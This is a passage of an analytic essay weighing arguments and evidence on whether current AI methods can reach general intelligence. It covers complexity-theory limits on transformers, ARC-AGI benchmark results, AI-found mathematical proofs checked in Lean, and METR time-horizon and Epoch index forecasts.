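The simple formula gives absurd results when applied to people. It implies that someone who gets 99 per cent of steps right would complete a thousand-step project about once in 23,000 attempts. People finish such projects because they reread, test, ask colleagues and fix their mistakes. So the argument cannot show that a system which works step by step must fail at long tasks. It does show that success depends on the rate of mistakes that survive checking, but only measurements of finished systems can show how fast that rate is falling.

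### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred, before it produces a token. Each layer does a huge number of calculations in parallel, but the layers run one after another, so the model can do at most about a hundred rounds of computation per token, however hard the question is.

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit on transformers whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Anything such a model can compute in one pass belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with gates that count their inputs. Most complexity theorists believe that many easy-looking problems lie outside TC⁰. One is to give the final order of five cups after a list of rearrangements. If they are right, no such transformer with a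 fixed number of layers can solve this problem in one pass for lists of every length, however wide it is and however much text its developers train it on.

The restriction applies to one pass, but a model that reasons at length makes many passes. It can write down the order of the cups after the first rearrangement, read that back, apply the second, and so on. In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps. If the number of intermediate tokens grows with the logarithm of the input length, it helps little. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, a slightly modified transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed set of states, including one that tracks the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial in the input length, such transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, which include nearly everything people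 regard as practical computation.

Deployed systems write long chains of reasoning and call conventional programs, so the one-pass limit does not apply to them, though it is why they need so many tokens. The second theorem supports scaling less than it seems to, because it shows that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Mistakes are also more likely to build up in a long chain.

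People face a similar restriction. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so a judgment made in half a second can involve only about a hundred sequential steps. For problems that need more steps, people think in stages or write things down, and few could follow a thousand rearrangements of five cups without notes.

### The intractability argument

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious claim against achieving AI through learning. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a program with human-like behaviour exists, but argue that no feasible procedure could find it from data. They conclude that a human-like system within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely.

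The thought experiment gives an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, advantages that no company has. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, present or future. She only needs to find a program below a certain size that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance, and her method need not succeed every time. The program's advantage over chance can be small, but it must not shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d, where n is the length of the description of a situation.

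The proof works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem is to look at labelled examples and decide which of two cases holds, given that one of them does: either a small, efficient program labels all the examples correctly, or no small program does noticeably better than flipping a coin. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable, meaning that the computation it requires becomes infeasible as the examples get longer. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and if it did not, the second would. That would solve an intractable problem quickly, so the fast method cannot exist.

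Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D is human behaviour in the thought experiment, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones where a cryptographic function scrambles the labels. The proof shows that no fast method can learn all of these distributions. But Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, and such a method could fail on the puzzle without any contradiction.

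Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it worked, would also rule out tasks that programs can already learn. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, and conclude that no program can learn to recognise the photographs, though programs have done so since 2012. One could even prove that it is intractable to learn whether a picture is darker than medium grey. Such tasks are learnable because their data have structure and because some networks suit that structure, as convolutional networks suit photographs. Human behaviour also has a great deal of structure; a person's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

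A defender might try to repair the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that is as hard as the puzzle. They could argue that people can carry out algorithms, and that some algorithms have outputs no one can learn to predict. Guerzhoy replies that people have small working memories and do long calculations on paper, and that learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. He also says that any repair needs an exact definition of "human-like", which no one has. He doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable.

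His main objection seems decisive. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the performance of existing systems. Van Rooij and colleagues say that today's AI fails to meet even their low standard, and that rigorous tests reveal its errors. Yet Chinchilla assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of about 14 per cent to the token a person had actually written, compared with less than 0.01 per cent for a random guess among tens of thousands of tokens. They can answer that the theorem concerns how difficulty grows with n, and that systems will fail as situations get more complex. But then we can't use the theorem to predict how systems will perform in situations of any particular size, including those that make up a working day.

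Children are another difficulty, because they learn to behave like people partly from examples. The obvious answer is that evolution gave them useful biases. If so, a network's design and earlier training might supply useful biases too. No result in complexity theory has shown whether engineers can find good enough ones with the resources available to them.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that AGI is impossible however much is spent on it, because producing it would require modelling a kind of system that mathematics cannot adequately model. The essay addresses the objection that brains are physical systems and that computers can in principle simulate any physical system. Opponents of its claim also cite universal approximation theorems, under which a large enough network can match any continuous function over a limited range as closely as one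 likes. These theorems are weak support for their case, since the network required may be larger than the Earth and the theorems don't provide a way to find its parameters.

The objection from physics is stronger, but it also rests on a conjecture, and a simulation that is possible in principle may never be practical. But an AI system doesn't need to model a brain to do the same tasks. Chess programs beat every human player without simulating a brain, and under a definition of AGI such as OpenAI's, which is based on economically valuable work, only the results matter.

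## Tests designed to need more than pattern matching

Most definitions of AGI judge a system by its results, but the same result can have different causes. A student who has memorised last year's answers can score as well as one who understands the subject, until the questions change. Researchers have therefore tried to write tests that nobody can pass from memory. Some use puzzles whose rules are new to the solver, and others make small changes to familiar problems. In 2026 AI companies began to supply another kind of evidence, proofs of theorems that no one had proved before.

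### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that AI researchers were wrong to measure skill at individual tasks such as chess, because developers can raise a program's skill at one task to almost any level by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By this measure, a program that needs a million games to reach the level a child reaches in twenty is less intelligent than the child, even if the program eventually plays better.

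He published the essay with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few pairs of coloured grids and then apply to a new grid. The puzzle below, invented for illustration, uses single-row grids, with letters for colours and dots for black cells.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | `. R R R . . . B` | `. B B B . . . .` |
| Example 2 | `. G . . Y Y . .` | `. . . . G G . .` |
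| Test | `P P P P . . O .` | ? |

Example 1 alone fits many rules, such as "turn red cells blue" or "a bar takes the colour of whatever lies to its right". Example 2 rules out both, because it has no red cells and the single cell lies to the left of the bar. In one rule that fits both examples, the bar takes the colour of the single cell, and the single cell disappears. That rule gives the answer `O O O O . . . .`, which a person can usually see within seconds.

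Real ARC puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. They assume only basic ideas about objects and geometry, so vocabulary and schooling give little advantage. But practice can make the rule familiar. A developer can train a model on a million similar generated puzzles, some of which will probably involve recolouring a large object to match a smaller one.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

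ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for machines for five years. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Language models became much larger over the same years but hardly improved on the test. Models that answer without reasoning at length still did poorly in 2026, which is good evidence that larger pretraining runs alone do not produce the ability to solve these puzzles.

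During the 2024 competition, the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent. One successful method was test-time training, in which a program adjusts its parameters using a puzzle's own examples before answering. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' report, called the fact that the puzzles remained unbeaten "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". In the same month the report came out, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with about 170 times as much compute.

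*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) concluded that progress had required moving beyond simply scaling the old paradigm. That is true if the old paradigm means pretraining. But o3 came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which refine the existing approach rather than replace it.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format, but its puzzles require several steps or rules that depend on context. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the older ones. The winners of that year's competition scored 24 per cent with a small model. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) records higher scores for commercial systems. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle, and the company Poetiq reached 54 per cent at $30 a puzzle by having Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its solutions. In February 2026 Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons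 for longer, scored 84.6 per cent.

The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that some of this came from practice. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included the phrase "Green (3)". ARC files do represent green as 3, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor that code. This shows that the model had seen ARC data, which is unsurprising because the puzzles have been online since 2019, but it doesn't show how much of the score depended on that data. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could go further, by having a model invent millions of puzzles and training it on its own confirmed solutions.

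### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the still puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to experiment, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan. The 25 public games serve only as a demonstration. The designers made the 110 private games harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

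The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level,

score = (h/a)²,

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25 per cent and one that takes 50 gets 4 per cent. Later levels carry more weight, and a level that the AI does not finish scores zero. A low score can therefore mean that a model failed most levels or that it finished them clumsily.

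When the foundation says people can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. The designers dropped games that did not meet this standard. One person who tried all the games would probably not finish them all. The baseline for each level comes only from the people who completed it.

At launch the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Part of the difficulty came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use. With a harness that researchers had designed around a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The foundation therefore used one plain interface for all models. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores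 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that this interface lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and that the model did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compact long conversations.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it both ways and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Harness | What the model keeps between actions | Best score | Cost of the run |
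|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chooses to write down | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, compacted when it gets long | 99.9% | $18,817 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, so the proper comparison is with 62.7 per cent, which is still an eightfold rise. Many reports compared Sol's score with the 99.9 per cent instead.

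The Provider Adapter arguably matches the human players' conditions more closely, since they could remember their thinking from one move to the next. With it, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning-length setting, compared with 17.5 to 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness. This suggests that Astra could usually work out the rules, and that most of its failures on the Standard harness came from losing track of its own work.

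ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The measure counts only moves in the game, so a model can think between moves for any length of time without penalty. The run cost about $340 per game, roughly twenty times what the foundation paid a person who attempted and completed one. The measure also leaves out what Astra learned in training, although prior knowledge was half of Chollet's definition.

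The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, called Astra a "step-function change" but not AGI. It said that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the open-ended real world. It had already said when the benchmark launched that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Another of its claims from the spring looks weaker. *ARC-AGI-3*, which lists Chollet as the benchmark's designer, said that current models' reasoning is tied to fields they already know and has limited ability to extend to new ones. Astra mastered 55 private games that were meant to be new. The claim could still be true if OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, but outsiders cannot check that.

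### Familiar problems with small changes

An easier way to detect memorisation is to alter a problem without changing what it takes to solve it. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, as one would expect if they had partly memorised the originals.

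In a harder variant, the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190 because the smaller kiwis still count, but several models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent, and by 17.5 per cent for o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model at the time. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

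Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that many of the smaller drops could be chance, and that the templates often produced larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. On 100 problems, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time has a standard error of about 2 points, and GPT-4o's score fell by less than one point when only names and numbers changed. The kiwi result is too large for either explanation, but people make similar mistakes. In a French experiment from around 1980, researchers told primary school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils calculated an answer. Both the pupils and the models had learned to use every figure in a school problem, which is a bad habit but doesn't show that they cannot reason.

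Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023. The models did well up to a certain puzzle size and then failed completely. Near that size, they also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they had tokens left. Supplying the solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

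Within days the researcher Alex Lawsen identified faults in the design. Solving the puzzle with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, and at ten tokens a move a full list would take over 300,000 tokens, several times what the models could write. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but the grader still marked the models wrong for not solving them. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, the models wrote it correctly.

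These objections explain only some of the failures. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests later in 2025, using only solvable river crossings, and found that models easily solved them with more than 100 pairs of passengers. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, which takes 255 moves and fits easily within their output limits. Some failures are expected because small error rates add up over many moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would complete the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks only 36 per cent of the time.

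Late in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues addressed that problem. They asked several copies of a small language model for each move and took a vote. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. People had supplied the method and divided up the work, so this is evidence about the system's reliability but not much about its ingenuity. Newer models can do some of the organising themselves. When ARC Prize let Astra run code during the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra wrote its own search programs and planners for each game, including one for mazes that it extended when guards appeared.

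The perturbation studies found real weaknesses in the models of 2024 and 2025, but they are poor evidence of a limit on the whole approach. Scores generally fell less for stronger models than for weaker ones, and several of the failures disappeared when researchers changed the answer format.

### Mathematics beyond the answer key

FrontierMath was meant to stay out of reach of AI models for years. Mathematicians wrote new problems for Epoch AI with answers that a program can check, and the hardest, Tier 4, are research-level. The best model solved about 5 per cent of Tier 4 in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98 per cent. Epoch AI had corrected errors in a large share of FrontierMath's problems that June, so the two figures are not from exactly the same set. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access to many of the problems and answers, although Epoch AI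 held some back.

An unsolved problem has no answer to leak. Epoch AI keeps a separate collection of unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. AI companies have meanwhile tried more famous ones. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI sent the proof to outside mathematicians, and nine of them wrote a companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on ten long-standing problems.

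The next, much larger claim concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, asks whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that it can, at least when a smooth force acts on the fluid. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tried the model on all six unsolved prize problems and did not expect it to solve any. As many as 10,000 agents worked on this one for 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the tokens would have cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

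It is hard to say how much of the proof was new. Mathematicians expected this problem to be the next of the seven to be solved, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were close to a solution, working partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw their work, but concedes that its models may have improved partly through de-identified records of how the pair used its products.

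In October OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts. Later that month the company announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis, which is half of another Millennium problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, this proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

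On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he says he chose the approach himself and Claude then "far outpaced me". He admits he does not fully understand the result.

### What checkers and experts have confirmed

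Most of these proofs are too long or too badly written for people to check quickly, so people rely on Lean, a programming language for mathematics, to check them. The prover writes out every step, and a small program called the kernel rejects any step that does not follow. The code may still prove a slightly different statement from the one people care about, or exploit a bug in Lean itself. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, warns that AI-written code therefore needs specific tests.

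The Riemann proof passed those tests within a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different languages then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

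Other results have had less scrutiny.

| Result | What outsiders have confirmed | What is missing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Statement and proof, in Lean | A full account that people can read, as of December | International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | The Lean code compiles, and mathematicians accept the result | A paper that matches the code | Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* |
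| Yang–Mills existence | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI matched the Lean code to the problem | The 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released by mid-November | Mint |
| The 722 manuscripts | About 45% came with some Lean code | Systematic tests of that code, as of 12 November | Xena |
| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis | Experts had only begun to study the output in late October | An independent verdict | Hindustan Times |
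| Navier–Stokes without a force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | Nothing, as of 22 November | A numerical certificate that the proof depends on | Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* |

Roughly 400 of the 722 manuscripts had no Lean code, and OpenAI has retracted three of those because of a sign error. That count includes only the errors people have found so far.

A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes case by comparing the paper with the code. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the result among formalised theorems. The theorem is therefore better supported than the 166-page paper that announced it.

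### General ability, or targets that yield to training and search

An optimist can take all this as evidence of general ability, since a model that masters unfamiliar games and proves new theorems is doing what Chollet said skill alone could not do. A sceptic can answer that developers will reach any precisely specified target if they spend enough on training and search, and that their success is weak evidence about work without such a target. The ARC Prize Foundation's view of reasoning models is close to the sceptic's. It holds that they can automate any field in which the underlying model has enough knowledge and something supplies exact feedback, and mathematics in Lean fits that description very well.

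Training to the test, in its ordinary sense, cannot explain the Riemann proof, because nobody had a proof to train on. Search alone cannot explain it either. Lean lets a model check each lemma separately, which breaks an impossible search into many feasible ones, but a person or model still has to choose lemmas that lead towards a proof. A person chose the overall approach and Claude supplied much of the rest, so at least some of the judgement in choosing lemmas came from the model.

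Even the sceptical reading implies that current methods need no new foundations wherever people can write a reliable check, because it holds that training and search can meet any well-specified target. The remaining disagreement is about work that nobody can check automatically, and the experiments on reinforcement learning provide little evidence about that work.

Scores on the day a new test appears might help settle the matter. Frontier models have started low on each version of ARC and climbed later, as the sceptic would predict. But the designers aim for puzzles that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), and current models will always start low on a test built around their failures. In a fairer experiment, people would write games without consulting any model, keep all the games that other people can solve, and test models whose training ended before the games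 existed. A generally able model should do about as well on the first day as a year later. A company could also train a model without any grid puzzles or games and measure how far its ARC-AGI-3 score falls.

To judge how good models are at mathematics, outsiders need to know how often they fail. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that it had not said how many other problems it had tried. One success in six attempts at the Millennium problems is astonishing, but ten successes could come from twenty attempts or two thousand, which would imply very different abilities. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes First Proof, a set of ten research-level questions from February 2026 that avoids this difficulty because mathematicians fixed the list in advance.

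The new proofs also provide an unplanned test of whether the models can explain why a result is true. Mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis mainly for that explanation, and James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes paper. No program can check whether an explanation is illuminating. If the models that found these proofs soon write accounts that teach number theorists something, they can do more than meet targets that can be checked automatically. If the proofs keep getting longer and the explanations stay poor, the sceptic's reading will look more plausible.

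## Measured trends in finished systems

Scores on the ARC puzzles and FrontierMath rose from almost zero to almost perfect, and a forecaster can't extrapolate a trend past a perfect score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with no maximum. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by the time a skilled person would need for them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this "time horizon" and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

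### How METR estimates a time horizon

By early 2026 METR had 228 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score all of them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do a task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Because these people are new to the task, METR likens a two-hour task in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

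Each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task, while h and β are constants fitted for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 0.6, which is roughly the value that follows from METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80 per cent horizon is a tenth of the 50 per cent one. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes.

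A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds, on average, at about half of the tasks that take people two hours. The model usually finishes much faster than people do, and its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
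|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first five values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which also gives doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These rates depend on the choice of tasks. With METR's older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Replacing that set raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent.

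In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalised steep curves and so made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50 per cent success at a longer task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The table's value for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the first five values do not.

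METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because its suite has too few long tasks. None takes longer than 30 hours and only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The other lengths are estimates, and METR's analysis suggests that about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four. A model that passes most of the long tasks also has few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half, so the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its record had improved. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the horizon fell to about 7 hours.

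The older suite had a similar gap at shorter task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that mattered in 2025, and that their topics were public. A company could have raised its score by training on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to.

These problems make comparisons between rival models nearly useless, but they affect the long trend much less. An error of a factor of two shifts a model's measured horizon by one doubling, and the horizon has doubled more than a dozen times since 2019.

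METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

### Extrapolating to a working month

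Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect AGI late should revise their assumptions once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. METR counts a working month as 167 hours. In May 2026 the best 80 per cent horizon, that of Mythos Preview, was about 3 hours. Getting from 3 hours to 167 takes

log₂(167/3) ≈ 5.8 doublings.

If each doubling takes four months, the total is 23 months, which gives spring 2028. If each takes seven months, the total is 41 months, which gives autumn 2029. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the starting value at 4 hours, which would make both dates two or three months earlier.

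The 50 per cent horizon should reach the one-month mark sooner. If the working week reported for Astra is a 50 per cent figure, that mark is two doublings away, and at 3.6 months per doubling the horizon would reach it in spring 2027, about a year before the 80 per cent horizon does.

All these dates assume that the doubling time holds, although growth in compute may slow. The 80 per cent dates also assume that β stays the same, so that both horizons rise together. METR has some support for this, because a single β shared by all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate β for each model. But METR gets both horizons from the same curve and does not measure its upper part separately. Other reasonable curves can up to double recent 80 per cent values. In the discussion under *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong reanalysis, one participant said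 that estimates of 80 per cent horizons mostly reflect the analyst's prior assumptions.

The arithmetic also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed that easy range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the rapid growth measured since 2023 may come from the choice of tasks rather than from better models. This doesn't explain the doublings since early 2025, which happened above that range.

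It is also unclear what a month-long horizon would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve colleagues, and an unnoticed error has more chances to spoil a long project. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) said its suite had no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a person. The suite cannot be used to determine whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a person's job alone or only with the usual feedback from a manager.

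Finally, the dates apply to software and similar work. METR tried the method on other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed greatly in length. For tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and similar work. At four months per doubling, this work is about two years behind.

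### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many existing tests into one number. No single test works for this over several years, because GPT-4 would score close to zero on the hard tests of 2026 and current models get nearly full marks on those of 2023. But models released close together share some useful tests, and these overlaps can link the whole series. In simplified form,

score of model m on test b = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b (C_m − D_b))),

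where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the test's difficulty and a_b is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI fits all these values together. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' scores and not from human working times. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixed GPT-5 at 150 by convention.

Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by about 90 per cent after April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The pace has been roughly steady since then, and Epoch's later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, 17 points more than GPT-5 did 13 months earlier. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже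 самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Progress inside the companies may be faster than progress in public releases. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration appears only when one counts unreleased models. Naam thinks much of it was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which would explain why the overall frontier has kept a steady pace. Outsiders cannot easily judge between these two views, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR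 found most informative.

The index and the time horizon agree quite well. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon, so at 14 to 16 points a year the horizon would double about every four months. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the rule is based on models METR had already measured, and both measures rely mainly on tasks with checkable answers.

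### Scaling, or new ideas arriving on time

Between GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra, developers went from just pretraining larger models to training them on people's ratings, then to RL on checkable problems, and then to building agents that use tools. The time horizon kept doubling throughout.

Someone who thinks scaling suffices can conclude that no particular invention matters much. Growing budgets pay for many researchers to try many things, some of which work, so one can forecast overall progress without knowing what the next method will be. Moore's law, for example, outlasted several changes in how manufacturers made chips.

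The same line can also be a series of separate curves that each flatten out. Suppose every method produces four doublings and then no further gains. If a new method always arrives just as the old one runs out, the chart shows a straight line, even just before new methods stop arriving.

The acceleration in 2024 is evidence that ideas contributed to progress. OpenAI released o1 that year, and a steady increase in compute would not by itself have nearly doubled the slope of Epoch AI's index. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute. RL now uses most of the compute, yet METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months. Either RL has kept growth fast for longer than the essay predicted, or something else is now doing so.

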